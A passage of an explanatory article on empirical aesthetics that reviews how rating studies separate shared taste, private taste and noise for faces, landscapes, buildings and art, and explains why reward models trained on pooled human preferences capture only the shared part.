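# Shared and individual taste: what studies of aesthetic agreement show, and what they imply for rewarding AI creative writing with pooled approval

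## How ratings are split into shared taste, private taste and noise

Empirical aesthetics is the branch of psychology that studies what people find beautiful or enjoyable, mostly by asking them to rate things such as faces, paintings, landscapes, wines and poems. One of its oldest questions is how much a person's liking for something depends on the thing and how much on the person. Both matter. People agree more than they would if taste were entirely individual, but less than they would if beauty were entirely a property of objects and people differed only by mistake. How much they agree depends on what they are rating. The question now has practical importance too, because developers use the approval of many people to train AI language models, and those models write stories and poems.

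Pombo, Igdalova and Pelli (2024), in *Consensus and contention in beauty judgment*, study agreement about beauty through variance, or how widely ratings scatter. They use eight images to show that an average can hide disagreement. Twenty-five people rated each image on a 7-point scale, and all eight averaged roughly 3.5 to 3.9. But a bull terrier and some tacos drew many very low and very high ratings, while most people rated a bookshop and a stand of reeds near the middle.

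Two people may rate the terrier differently because one loves dogs, gives everything high marks, or was not paying attention. The standard method separates these causes of disagreement.

### The rating equation

Suppose that a group of people all rate the same set of items. Each rating is then a sum of five parts:

rating = overall mean + item effect + rater effect + rater-by-item effect + noise

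The overall mean is the average of all the ratings. The item effect is how much more or less people in general like this item than the average item. The rater effect is how much higher or lower this person's ratings run than other people's, across all items. The rater-by-item effect is how much more or less this person consistently likes this particular item than you would expect from the item and rater effects. Noise is whatever changes when the same person rates the same item again.

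The model treats the parts as independent, so their variances add up to the total variance of the ratings. Shared taste is the variance of the item effect, which is large when some poems are widely liked and others widely disliked. Private taste is the variance of the rater-by-item effect. Hönekopp (2006), in *Once more*, brought this approach to the study of facial beauty. He argued that researchers had been misreading Cronbach's alpha, which measures how reliable a group's average is, as evidence that individuals agree.

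Researchers who collect human labels for machine learning use much the same split, but they often interpret it differently. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) divides labelling errors into parts due to the item, lasting tendencies of the labeller, and passing circumstances such as fatigue. Chew and colleagues observe that machine learning research commonly treats all disagreement as noise. A labeller who consistently disagrees with others about a factual claim may simply be wrong, but someone who consistently prefers a different poem is not. Their framework therefore has a second version in which the true label may differ from person to person.

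### Why people must rate the same items twice

Nora gives a ballad 4 out of 10, where her general rating habits and the ballad's popularity would predict 6. She may dislike ballads, or she may have been tired. We can't tell from a single rating, because it combines her particular response to the ballad (the rater-by-item effect) with noise. Adding more readers doesn't help, because each new reader's rating also combines the two. Separating them requires asking Nora to rate the ballad again. A second 4 would suggest that the difference reflects her taste, while an 8 would suggest noise.

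The same limit applies when people choose between two items instead of scoring them. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove this in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* for anonymous one-off choices, the usual data for training language models. If readers split evenly between two poems, half may firmly prefer one and half the other. Or every reader may be choosing at random, or may have no preference and answer only because an answer is required. All of these populations produce the same 50-50 split, and no statistical test can tell them apart.

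Repeats break part of the tie. Saravanan and colleagues compare how often two different people disagree about a pair with how often one person disagrees with their own earlier choice. With choices coded +1 and −1, the gap between the two rates equals half the variance, across people, of each person's average answer. In the firmly divided population, different people disagree half the time and nobody disagrees with themselves, so the gap is one half. Among the coin-tossers both rates are one half and the gap is zero. (Separating coin-tossers from people with no preference takes a further change, which is to let people abstain.)

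All this assumes that people judge afresh the second time. If they remember their first rating and repeat it to be consistent, noise looks smaller than it is and private taste looks larger. Pombo, Brielmann and Pelli (2023) tested for this problem in *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment*. In their first experiment, 50 people rated 75 photographs, each paired with a short name such as Brooke or Fred. They later rated the photographs again, and also rated them from the names alone. The differences from the original ratings had nearly seven times as much variance when people rated from the names as when they saw the photographs again, which suggests that people remember their own ratings poorly when there are many of them. Pombo and colleagues estimate that memory distorts the variance of repeated ratings by only about 10 percent when a set has nine or more items, but it is a serious problem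 with a single item.

The interval between ratings also affects what gets counted as noise. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) brought their raters back after a week, whereas other studies repeat the ratings within one sitting. Over a week some people will really have changed their minds, and the equation counts that as noise too, because it treats any instability in a person's ratings as noise, whatever the cause.

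### The ambiguous rater effect

It is unclear whether the rater effect reflects taste or habits in using the scale. *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared* (Bignardi, Smit and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people who rate the same three images 1, 2, 3 and 5, 6, 7. They agree perfectly about the order, but their averages are four points apart. The second person may take more pleasure in images or just use the upper end of any scale.

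One way to test this is to check whether the habit carries over to a task unrelated to beauty. Bignardi and colleagues used data from twins who rated the same faces for attractiveness and for dominance. People who gave high ratings on one task tended to give high ratings on the other, so scale habits play a part. But after the researchers subtracted the influence of the dominance ratings, twins still resembled each other in their average attractiveness ratings about as much as before. Those averages therefore probably reflect something besides scale use, although subtracting one control task cannot remove every response habit. Because average ratings may still mix taste with scale use, another study, *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, counts only the rater-by-item effect as private.

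When people choose between two items, the problem goes away. A generous reader is generous to both poems, and the generosity cancels.

### Three correlations

Much of the literature reports correlations instead of variances. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two lists of ratings rise and fall together. Differences in average level don't change it, so it excludes the rater effect.

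Pairwise agreement is the correlation between two people's ratings of the same items, averaged over pairs of people. Retest reliability is the correlation between one person's first and second ratings of the same items. Taste-typicality is the correlation between one person's ratings and the average ratings of everyone else.

Taste-typicality measures how closely a person's ratings match the average, so two people can be equally typical and still have different tastes. If each of two readers correlates 0.5 with the average, the correlation between them can lie anywhere from −0.5 to 1. Bignardi and colleagues raise this problem with earlier twin studies that used typicality as a stand-in for individual preference.

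Apart from the rater effect, the variation in ratings under the rating equation comes from shared taste, private taste and noise. Pairwise agreement is the proportion of this variation that comes from shared taste, since that is all two strangers have in common. Retest reliability is the proportion that comes from shared and private taste together, since a person brings both to the second rating.

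### The beholder index

Hönekopp's beholder index condenses the variances into one number. It leaves noise out and measures what proportion of stable taste is private. Leder and colleagues set out both of its versions, which differ in their treatment of the rater effect. With V for variance:

bi₁ = V(rater-by-item) / [V(rater-by-item) + V(item)]

bi₂ = [V(rater-by-item) + V(rater)] / [V(rater-by-item) + V(rater) + V(item)]

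The basic version, bi₁, treats the rater effect as a difference in how people use the scale. The alternative, bi₂, counts it as private taste, so it is never lower than bi₁. In both versions, 0 means that all stable taste is shared and 1 means that all of it is private.

In this invented example of the arithmetic, three readers score four poems from 1 to 10, then score them again a month later. Each cell holds the first and second scores.

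| | Sonnet | Ballad | Haiku | Limerick | Reader's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nora | 8, 10 | 6, 4 | 7, 7 | 3, 3 | 6 |
| Piet | 6, 6 | 6, 8 | 5, 3 | 3, 3 | 5 |
| Sam | 7, 5 | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | 3, 3 | 4 |
| Poem's average | 7 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The calculation starts with noise because the other estimates need correcting for it. In six of the twelve cells, the reader's two scores differ by 2 points, and in the other six they are identical. The variance of a pair of scores is half the squared difference, so it is 2 in the first six cells and 0 in the rest. The noise variance is the average across all twelve cells, which is 1.

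The next step is to estimate private taste. Piet is an average marker and the ballad is an average poem, so his expected score for it is 5. His two scores average 7, which leaves +2. Doing the same subtraction for every rater and poem gives Nora +1, −1, +1, −1 across the four poems, Piet −1, +2, −1, 0, and Sam 0, −1, 0, +1. The squares of these leftovers add up to 12. We divide by 6, because only 6 leftovers are free to vary when every row and column must sum to zero, and get 2. But each leftover comes from an average of two scores, so this 2 still includes half the noise variance, which is 0.5. Subtracting that leaves 1.5 for private taste.

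The poems' averages (7, 5, 5, 3) have a variance of 2.67. Some of that is chance, because each average includes the leftovers of only three readers. Subtracting a third of the leftover variance (2/3, or 0.67) leaves 2 for shared taste. The readers' averages have a variance of 1. Each covers four poems, so subtracting a quarter of the leftover variance (2/4, or 0.5) leaves a rater variance of 0.5.

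So bi₁ is 1.5 / 3.5, or 0.43, and bi₂ is 2 / 4, or 0.5. A little under half of these readers' stable taste is private, or exactly half if Nora's high marks reflect real enthusiasm. With only one score per cell, we could have measured private taste and noise only as a combined 2.5, and bi₁ could have been anything from 0, if that were all noise, to 0.56, if it were all taste.

The same variances imply a pairwise agreement of 2 / 4.5, or 0.44, and a retest reliability of 3.5 / 4.5, or 0.78. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.57, which is 1 minus bi₁. We can therefore roughly estimate bi₁ for any study that reports both correlations, even if nobody has calculated it. The estimate is very rough when the study is as small as this one. Calculated directly from the table, the average correlation between readers is 0.65 on the first occasion and 0.25 on the second.

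### Reading agreement against retest reliability

To interpret a correlation of 0.4 between different people's ratings, we need to know how consistently each person rates the same works twice. If people's first and second ratings correlate at 0.45, then 0.4 is close to the maximum possible agreement, and nearly all stable taste is shared. If they correlate at 0.9, more than half of stable taste is private.

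Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, show the difference with real ratings. Sixty students at the University of York each rated 200 photographs of faces for a single trait on a 7-point scale, with ten students assigned to each trait. Half of the faces belonged to international celebrities and half to people the students could not recognise. The students then rated the whole set again in a new order. They learned of this second round only after finishing the first, so they had no reason to memorise their answers.

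For how masculine or feminine the unfamiliar faces looked, two different students' ratings correlated 0.79 on average, almost as high as the 0.87 between a student's own first and repeat ratings. For dominance, the figures were 0.37 between students and 0.62 within a student. Students were less consistent about dominance, which would lower agreement, but the drop from 0.62 to 0.37 is too large for inconsistency to explain, so they also held stable, differing views about who looked dominant. Dividing agreement by retest reliability gives the shared part of stable judgement, which leaves a private part of about a tenth for gender and four tenths for dominance.

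Kramer and colleagues also calculated bi₁, which gives private judgement a larger share, at 21 percent for gender and 55 percent for dominance. Part of the gap probably comes from differences in how widely people spread their scores. The ratings of a student who uses the whole scale can correlate perfectly with those of a student who stays between 3 and 5, yet the variance method counts the difference in spread as a rater-by-item effect. For a third set of figures, Kramer and colleagues square the pairwise correlation, which lowers shared judgement to 62 percent for gender and 14 percent for dominance. Squaring is hard to justify as a measure of shared taste, because under the rating equation the unsquared correlation is already the shared proportion. The squared correlation is the proportion of the variance in one person's ratings, noise included, that another person's ratings would predict.

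Each value rests on ten students, so the order of the traits is more trustworthy than the exact values. The order also makes sense. Measured by bi₁, the shared part of stable judgements of unfamiliar faces was highest for age, at 82 percent. It was 69 percent for attractiveness and 59 percent for trustworthiness. It was 18 percent for how much each face resembled the student's own mother or father, the one question on which people had no reason to agree.

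### What the choice of items does to the result

The beholder index depends on both the people and the items they rate. When the items have similar average ratings, the ratings show little shared taste. In the invented table, everyone likes the sonnet fairly well and nobody likes the limerick. If those two poems are removed, the ballad and the haiku remain, and both average 5. The ratings then show no shared taste, and the index rises from 0.43 to 1 even though no reader has changed a score.

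This happens in real studies too. Hönekopp warned that a homogeneous set can exaggerate private taste. Leder and colleagues therefore ran preliminary studies in which 27 people rated 125 abstract paintings, then selected equal numbers of better-liked and less-liked ones. In Kramer and colleagues' data bi₁ for attractiveness was 0.31, against 0.49 in one of Hönekopp's experiments. Kramer and colleagues suspect that the faces explain the difference, since theirs ranged from about 20 to 70 years old and Hönekopp's only from 16 to 37, and students tend to agree in rating older faces lower. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* (2023) reports a direct comparison in which more diverse faces raised the shared part of the variance. Yes-or-no responses also yielded more shared variance than scales with several points. Any claim that people agree more about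 one kind of thing than another therefore depends on how the researchers chose their examples, including claims from experiments that compare faces with landscapes, buildings and art.

### How pooled approval trains a language model

Pooled approval means ratings or choices by many people, combined into one score per item without regard to who gave them. Developers use it to train language models through reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model that can already follow instructions writes two responses to the same prompt, and an annotator, someone the developer pays or recruits, picks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because people are inconsistent when they assign scores directly, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. Human judgement is expensive, so developers use the collected choices to train a second model, the reward model, to stand in for the annotators.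 The reward model gives each response a single number. In the usual formula, which *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) sets out, the probability that an annotator prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two numbers: equal scores mean a 50 percent chance, and a lead of 1 point means about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until they predict the recorded choices as well as possible. The developer then trains the language model to write responses that score highly, with a penalty that, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), keeps it from drifting too far from where it started. Because the formula includes the prompt and the responses but not the annotator, the reward model learns what the rating equation calls an item effect, and private taste and noise both end up in the part it cannot predict.

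## Rating experiments on faces, landscapes, architecture and art

In *Beauty and the beholder* (2010), the psychologists Vessel and Rubin showed people pairs of pictures and asked which they preferred. Some were photographs of real scenes, and the rest were abstract images such as fractals, kaleidoscope patterns and views through a microscope. People agreed far more about the scenes than about the abstract images.

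Tractinsky and Klimov (2022) review these results in *Beautiful secrets* because they want to replace passwords with people's taste in pictures, which can work only if taste is stable and differs from person to person. They report pairwise agreement of 0.46 for real scenes and 0.20 for abstract images. People were about equally consistent with themselves on both (0.71 and 0.67), so they weren't just choosing at random among the abstract images. Dividing agreement by consistency suggests that about 65 percent of stable taste was shared for scenes and 30 percent for abstract images.

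Those proportions are probably a little high. Chamberlain (2022) explains in *The interplay of objective and subjective factors in empirical aesthetics* that the consistency figures compare the first half of a session with the second. Half a session contains fewer choices than a whole one, so its results are noisier. The comparison also can't show whether people would have made the same choices a month later.

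### Five kinds of picture

A category like "real scenes" includes both beaches and car parks. *Stronger shared taste for natural aesthetic domains than for artifacts* (Vessel, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) used narrower categories: faces, natural landscapes, building exteriors, building interiors and artworks. In its first experiment, a different group of people judged each kind of picture.

In *Beautiful nature* (Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, 2018), people rated how pleasing they found each image. In a separate task, they could keep an image on the screen longer by tapping keys rapidly. Because tapping takes effort, it measures how much people want to go on looking, and it is harder to do out of politeness than giving a high rating. In both tasks, people agreed most about faces, then about landscapes, and very little about architecture or art.

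Different people had judged each kind of picture, so the gap in agreement might have come from differences between the groups. Vessel and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which the same people judged landscapes and building exteriors, which they considered the best-matched kinds of picture. People again agreed more about landscapes, although each person rated buildings no less consistently. Tractinsky and Klimov report that shared taste accounted for about a third of the variance in ratings of landscapes and a fifth in ratings of exteriors.

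### What the percentages measure

Chamberlain's review gives agreement in the 2018 study as 66 percent for faces, 29 percent for landscapes, 12 percent for architecture and 8 percent for art, but does not name the statistic. It also prints Vessel and Rubin's correlations of 0.46 and 0.20 as 46 and 20 percent, so these percentages may be correlations too. They could be correlations between pairs of people or between each person and the group, or the squares of either.

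*Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment*, a later paper that Vessel co-wrote, gives the 2018 results as average taste-typicality (or "mean-minus-one") scores, which measure how closely each person's ratings follow the group's. Those scores are much higher than Chamberlain's percentages, so hers cannot be typicality scores.

| | Average taste-typicality | Typicality squared | Chamberlain's figure |
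| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faces | 0.85 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Landscapes | 0.60 | 0.36 | 29% |
| Architecture | 0.38–0.40 | 0.14–0.16 | 12% |
| Artworks | 0.31 | 0.10 | 8% |

The squares come much closer because averaging over many people largely cancels private tastes and noise, which leaves nearly pure shared taste. One person's ratings still contain private taste and noise, so under the rating equation the correlation between that person and a large group is roughly the square root of pairwise agreement. Squaring it therefore gives roughly the pairwise agreement. Chamberlain's percentages are most likely pairwise correlations, or else the proportion of variance due to shared taste, which is nearly the same thing. They can't be squared pairwise correlations, because 66 percent would then mean that two people's ratings of faces correlate at 0.81. Tractinsky and Klimov put retest reliability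 in the study at around 0.7, and people should not agree with strangers more than they agree with themselves.

The 66 percent figure is the share of variation in ratings that comes from some faces being more widely liked than others, not the share of faces on which two people agree. Retest reliability is near 0.7, so about 30 percent of the variation is noise and the highest possible figure is about 70 percent. The 8 percent for artworks is therefore roughly a ninth of the variation that reflects stable taste.

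By the same arithmetic, taste in faces would be almost entirely shared, which is hard to believe given the other studies of faces. The underlying figure of 0.85 is also in some doubt, because *Judgments of mathematical beauty are resistant to revision through external opinion* gives the typicality for faces in the 2018 study as about 0.7, and the square of 0.7 is only 0.49. Chamberlain describes the faces as ethnically diverse, and a more varied set tends to produce more agreement. The order of the categories is more certain than the number for faces.

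### Faces and abstract paintings

Hönekopp ran three experiments on facial attractiveness with different sets of faces and raters, and concluded that private taste counts for about as much as shared taste. The exact split depends partly on how the index treats the tendency of some raters to give higher scores overall. For women judging men, Leder and colleagues quote his results as a private share of 0.37 if that tendency is only a habit of using the scale, and 0.53 if it is taste.

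Leder and colleagues then applied his method to art. They recruited 95 heterosexual women aged 19 to 33, mostly psychology undergraduates at the University of Vienna and none of them art experts. Each woman rated 100 photographs of men's faces and 100 abstract paintings. The women first saw every picture in a set for two seconds, to get a sense of the range, and then saw each one again for five seconds and rated it from 1 to 7. They repeated the whole procedure a week later.

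About half of the women rated the pictures by their own taste, and the other half rated them as they thought people in general would. The first group's instructions stressed "personal taste" in capital letters, which may have encouraged more individual ratings. The table shows the variance from each source, with its rounded percentage of the total in brackets.

| Source of variance | Paintings, own taste | Paintings, others' taste | Faces, own taste | Faces, others' taste |
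| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shared taste | 0.46 (16%) | 0.45 (18%) | 1.18 (45%) | 1.43 (51%) |
| Private taste | 1.34 (47%) | 0.97 (38%) | 0.68 (26%) | 0.54 (19%) |
| Rater effect | 0.38 (13%) | 0.27 (11%) | 0.26 (10%) | 0.17 (6%) |
| Differences between sessions | 0.05 (2%) | 0.05 (2%) | 0.04 (2%) | 0.12 (4%) |
| Noise | 0.65 (23%) | 0.79 (31%) | 0.48 (18%) | 0.55 (20%) |
| Beholder index bi₁ | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
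| Beholder index bi₂ | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

Among the women who used their own taste, bi₁ was 0.74 for paintings and 0.36 for faces. The gap arose because shared taste had less than half as much variance for paintings as for faces, while private taste had about twice as much. Noise was only moderately higher for paintings. The women had definite opinions about abstract art, which differed from one woman to another and mostly stayed the same a week later.

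Two women's ratings of the paintings correlated at about 0.2, while each woman's two sets of ratings correlated at 0.71 on average. For faces, correlations between raters ranged from 0.48 to 0.58, and retest reliability was 0.80.

The study also shows why Hönekopp objected to using Cronbach's alpha as evidence of agreement. With about 47 women in each group, their average ratings can be very reliable even when any two women agree only slightly, so the alpha of 0.92 for the paintings does not mean the women were nearly unanimous.

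Leder and colleagues give no significance tests for the indices because they knew of no adequate test. The gap between 0.74 and 0.36 is large, and the result for faces is almost the same as Hönekopp's for women judging men. Still, the experiment compares one kind of art with one kind of face, both rated by young women in Vienna. It provides no index for portraits or landscape paintings, which have subjects people can recognise.

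### Guessing what other people like

The women who rated by other people's taste knew what the public likes in a face. Their average ratings of the 100 faces correlated at 0.98 with those of the women who rated by their own taste. Shared taste accounted for 51 percent of the variance in their ratings, compared with 45 percent for the women who used their own taste, as expected if they put aside their own preferences and applied a common standard.

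For paintings the correlation was only 0.64. Each group's averages were reliable enough that the correlation could have been about 0.92 if both groups had been responding to the same qualities. So the women shared some beliefs about what other people like in abstract art, and those beliefs were partly wrong.

The instruction lowered the index for paintings from 0.74 to 0.68, but this is weak evidence that the women had found a public standard, because the variance due to shared taste did not rise. The variance due to private taste fell and noise increased, as you might expect if the women had stopped consulting their own opinions and had little to replace them with. Leder and colleagues suggest that there may be hardly any common standard for abstract art, or that these women may have had too little experience of art to know it.

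The women also gave higher ratings when they rated on behalf of other people, by 0.7 points for paintings and 0.8 for faces. Leder and colleagues suggest that the students saw themselves as more critical than the public.

### Whether it matters that faces and landscapes affect behaviour

Vessel and colleagues argue that faces and landscapes matter to nearly everyone's behaviour in similar ways, so people process them similarly and like similar ones. Vessel suggests that judgements of faces and landscapes affect daily decisions more often than judgements of buildings and artworks do. Buildings and artworks don't matter to everyone in the same way, so personal experience has more influence on which ones people like.

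Buildings are hard to fit into this explanation because people choose homes and spend much of their lives indoors, so their judgements of buildings have consequences too. Vessel and colleagues can reply that the consequences differ from person to person, since one person needs a quiet study and another a large kitchen. Their experiments can't settle this because they used photographs, which leave out noise, warmth, and how easy a building is to live in. Agreement might be higher or lower for buildings people had used.

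People also agree about some artifacts. In *On the beauty of vases*, average taste-typicality was 0.64, slightly higher than the 0.60 for photographs of landscapes. The vases' mean beauty ratings ranged from 15 to 71, so the set included some that most people found ugly, and such a wide range raises agreement.

Natural scenes don't always produce much agreement either. In *Continuous ratings of movie watching*, 50 people watched 30-second videos of landscapes and dance performances. Average typicality for their overall ratings of the videos ranged from 0.39 to 0.54 for landscapes and from 0.31 to 0.43 for dance, depending on the group and session, and the difference was not statistically significant. It is also uncertain whether faces produce the most agreement, since people in Bignardi and colleagues' twin data agreed most about scenes.

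Behavioural relevance may still contribute to agreement about faces. But a simple division between natural things and artifacts does not fit the results for the vases or the dance videos, and it does not explain why people agree more about some paintings than others.

### Shared meanings

Vessel and Rubin instead proposed that people agree about a picture when it has a similar meaning for them, whether or not it shows something natural. A photograph of a garden reminds most people of something pleasant and a photograph of a concrete car park does not, so people who have lived similar lives like similar photographs. A fractal may remind one person of lace and another of mould, so they may disagree about it.

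Their second experiment supports this. They mixed the scenes and abstract images instead of showing them in separate blocks, so people had to rely mainly on visual features. Agreement fell considerably and became about the same for both kinds of image. If people had agreed about the scenes only because of their shapes and colours, they should have agreed as much when the images were mixed.

Schepman, Rodway and colleagues (2015), in *Shared liking and association valence for representational art but not abstract art*, tested the idea on artworks by little-known artists. In their first experiment, 18 students rated 20 paintings with recognisable subjects and 20 abstract ones. Pairwise agreement in liking was 0.33 for the representational paintings and 0.11 for the abstract ones. All the paintings are artifacts, so the gap can't come from a difference between nature and culture.

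The students also rated how colourful the pictures were, and agreed slightly more about the abstract works (0.55) than about the others (0.50). They were evidently looking at the abstract paintings and using the scale in similar ways, but they differed in how much they liked them.

In a second experiment, Schepman and colleagues asked 24 adults to look at 22 artworks, write down the thoughts each one brought to mind, and mark every thought as positive, neutral or negative. The average pleasantness of one person's thoughts correlated 0.29 with another's for art with recognisable subjects, but only 0.03 for abstract art. The correlations between people's liking ratings were 0.21 and 0.02, respectively. Works that prompted more pleasant thoughts were also liked more, particularly among those with recognisable subjects, where the correlation was 0.92.

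This is what Vessel and Rubin's explanation requires, but it does not show which comes first, because someone who already likes a painting may come up with nicer things to write about it. The 0.92 is also based on only 11 artworks. Nobody rated the pictures twice, so some of the low agreement about abstract art may be noise. Noise is unlikely to explain most of it, though, because Leder and colleagues found high retest reliability for abstract paintings.

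If shared meanings come from shared experience, they should take time to develop. Rodway, Kirkham and colleagues (2016), in *The Development of Shared Liking of Representational but not Abstract Art*, looked for this in 80 children at a primary school in Cheshire, 20 each at ages 4, 6, 8 and 10. The children gave ten recognisable and ten abstract artworks between one and five stars, and explained each rating. Pairwise agreement developed as follows:

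| Age | Recognisable subjects | Abstract art |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

Four-year-olds did not agree about either abstract art or art with recognisable subjects. Agreement about both had risen by age 6. After that, it kept rising for recognisable subjects but levelled off for abstract art, and the difference was statistically significant at ages 8 and 10. By age 10, the children agreed about recognisable subjects roughly as much as the students in Schepman and colleagues' study did.

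The youngest children could easily tell what the pictures showed. They mentioned the subject in 74 percent of their explanations for recognisable artworks, more often than the ten-year-olds did. So recognising a dog, for example, is not enough to produce agreement, and children may also need to have learned to feel the same way about dogs.

Rodway and colleagues acknowledge that the four-year-olds may not have understood the star scale, or might have given different stars on another day, which could explain their result. A second round of ratings would have shown whether this was so. The problem is less serious for the older children, who used the same scale for both kinds of art and agreed more about one than the other.

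The children's reasons give the theory only modest support. They seldom mentioned a memory or a personal connection, and the ten-year-olds did so in 11 percent of their explanations for recognisable works. But Rodway and colleagues mean something broader by association, including any interpretation of the subject that carries a feeling, and children may well have such thoughts without reporting them.

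Visual features have some influence of their own. *Visual features explain dynamic aesthetic experiences across distinct movie content* (2026) used measurable features of film images to predict how beautiful viewers found a film from moment to moment. The model also worked for viewers it had not been trained on, though less well for *Loving Vincent*, an animated film made from oil paintings, than for the nature film *Home*.

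Shared meanings explain why people agree more about recognisable art than abstract art better than behavioural relevance does. They don't so easily explain why people agree much less about buildings than about landscapes, since everyone recognises a house. The explanation could still hold if buildings remind people of more varied things than hills and lakes do. Researchers could test this by asking people to write down and rate their thoughts about photographs of buildings, as Schepman and colleagues did with paintings.

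### Exposure and art knowledge

People tend to like things more after seeing them often, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Chamberlain raises it as another possible source of agreement. Everyone sees faces every day, while people's experience of art varies widely. People may agree because they have grown used to the same things, even if nothing about those things is universally attractive. Chamberlain cites research in which adults and four-year-olds both paid attention to symmetrical patterns, but only the adults preferred them.

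Rodway and colleagues' results fit this explanation too. Older children have seen more dogs, beaches and storybook pictures, and probably not much more abstract art. The study cannot separate the effect of seeing dogs often from the effect of having pleasant thoughts about them.

Art history students offer a better test, since they have studied many of the same works. *Warm, lively, rough?* (Specker, Forster and colleagues, 2020) compared 50 of them with 50 psychology students in Vienna. The art history students scored about three times as high on a test of art knowledge. Both groups rated three abstract works, by Kandinsky, Miró and Fritz Winter, and lines and colours taken from them on 14 scales, then repeated the task at least two days later. Twelve scales covered what art historians call aesthetic effects, such as whether a painting seems warm or cold, and the other two covered liking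 and interest.

For the whole paintings, shared judgement outweighed private judgement on only three scales: warm or cold (bi₁ of 0.34), happy or sad (0.41), and heavy or light (0.43). Liking was 0.86 and interest 0.97, so people can agree that a painting is warm while disagreeing about whether they like it. A repeat with 50 new participants who were not art students found almost the same values for liking (0.85) and interest (0.95), though some other values changed considerably.

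Knowledge of art made no consistent difference to agreement. The art history students agreed with one another more than the psychology students did on eight of the 14 scales and less on six. On liking, their agreement index was 0.81, against 0.91 for the psychology students, a small difference in the direction expected from exposure. The art history students agreed more consistently than the psychology students only about the combined lines taken from each painting.

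This is weak evidence against the idea that studying art brings people's tastes together. Specker and colleagues used only three paintings, chosen to be fairly similar, which left little room for shared taste to appear. The values for liking are therefore probably too high, and they should not be compared with the 0.74 that Leder and colleagues obtained from 100 paintings. Students in their twenties also lack the experience of seasoned critics. Specker and colleagues point out that critics choose the words that suit a picture, whereas their participants had to apply all 14 scales to everything, even judging whether a single line was bodily or spiritual.

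Experimenters also remove much of the exposure that people share outside the laboratory. Leder and colleagues, Schepman and colleagues, and Rodway and colleagues all avoided well-known works so that reputation would not affect the ratings. *Art reaches within*, a brain-imaging study, used 109 unfamiliar museum pieces, chosen so that its 16 viewers would not all respond alike. Using unfamiliar works is sensible for studying a person's own response, but most people already know that a famous painting is famous when they first see it. Leder and colleagues think it plausible that famous works would show more shared taste.

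The choice of raters also matters. Most adults in these experiments on art were students in Vienna or Chester. Specker and colleagues argue that a more varied group would be unlikely to agree more, since even their very similar participants agreed so little. That may be right for abstract art, but Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, found that the amount and kind of disagreement can change when different groups rate the same artworks.

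## Twin studies and models of single raters: where individual taste comes from and what form it takes

Twin studies can test whether private taste comes from genes or experience. Identical twins have nearly the same genes, non-identical twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people, and both kinds usually grow up together. If private taste comes from genes, identical twins should share more of it than other siblings do, and if it comes from experience, people who grew up in the same home should share some of it.

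The usual method divides the differences between people on some measure into three parts. A is the part that goes with genes, also called heritability. C is the part that comes from the environment twins share, such as their home. E is everything else that makes two twins differ. Identical twins share all of A and C, so the correlation between their scores is A + C. Non-identical twins share only half of A, so theirs is A/2 + C. It follows that:

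A = 2 × (identical correlation − non-identical correlation)

C = identical correlation − A

E = 1 − identical correlation

For example, if scores correlate at 0.35 between identical twins and 0.20 between non-identical twins, A is 0.30, C is 0.05 and E is 0.65.

E includes noise, because an unreliable test makes twins look less alike than they are. The method also assumes that identical twins' surroundings are no more alike than those of non-identical twins. If they are more alike, A comes out too high. As Bignardi and colleagues stress, heritability describes differences within one population living in particular conditions, so a value of 0.30 does not mean that genes produced 30 percent of anybody's taste.

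### Twin studies of faces

In 2015 the psychologists Laura Germine, Jeremy Wilmer and colleagues published a large twin study of facial attractiveness. Neuroscience News' *Why Beauty Really is in the Eye of the Beholder* reports that they first tested more than 35,000 volunteers online and used the results to design a reliable test of individual preferences. Then 547 pairs of identical twins and 214 pairs of same-sex non-identical twins rated 200 faces.

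Germine and her colleagues attributed 78 percent of the differences in people's taste in faces to experiences that twins did not share, according to the New Statesman. Bignardi and colleagues give the genetic part as 22 percent, which leaves nothing for the family environment. Germine suggested that friends, partners and the media might shape this taste, but the study didn't measure these influences. The 78 percent is what remains after accounting for the similarities between twins.

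The study also estimated how much strangers agree. Medical News Today reports that two participants picked at random agreed 48 percent and disagreed 52 percent, after adjusting for each person's own inconsistency. (The New Statesman mistakenly reports the 48 percent as agreement between twins.) If these are shares of stable taste, the private share is about half, as Hönekopp also estimated.

In *Individual differences in trust evaluations are shaped mostly by environments, not genes*, Sutherland, Burton and colleagues (2020) used a similar design to study first impressions, asking 1,264 twins to rate faces for trustworthiness, attractiveness and dominance. Bignardi and colleagues give the heritability for attractiveness as 30 percent.

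*Once bitten, twice shy......twins study sheds light on trust*, a University of Aberdeen news item about this study, argues that the twins' ratings differed and that this rules out an overarching effect of genes. Differences between identical twins show that something besides genes affects their ratings, but they can't show how much genes matter without a comparison with non-identical twins.

A more serious problem is that both studies scored each twin by, roughly, the correlation between that twin's ratings and the average ratings of everyone else. This score measures how typical a twin's taste is, so identical twins with similar scores may still like different faces. The heritabilities of 22 and 30 percent therefore help explain why some people have more typical taste than others, but they explain little about why two people like different faces.

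### Why two people like different pictures

Bignardi and colleagues reanalysed the data from both studies to answer these two questions. Besides faces, the twins in Germine's study had rated abstract images and photographs of scenes, and those in Sutherland's had rated scenes. The reanalysis left out anyone whose first and second ratings of the same kind of picture correlated below 0.5.

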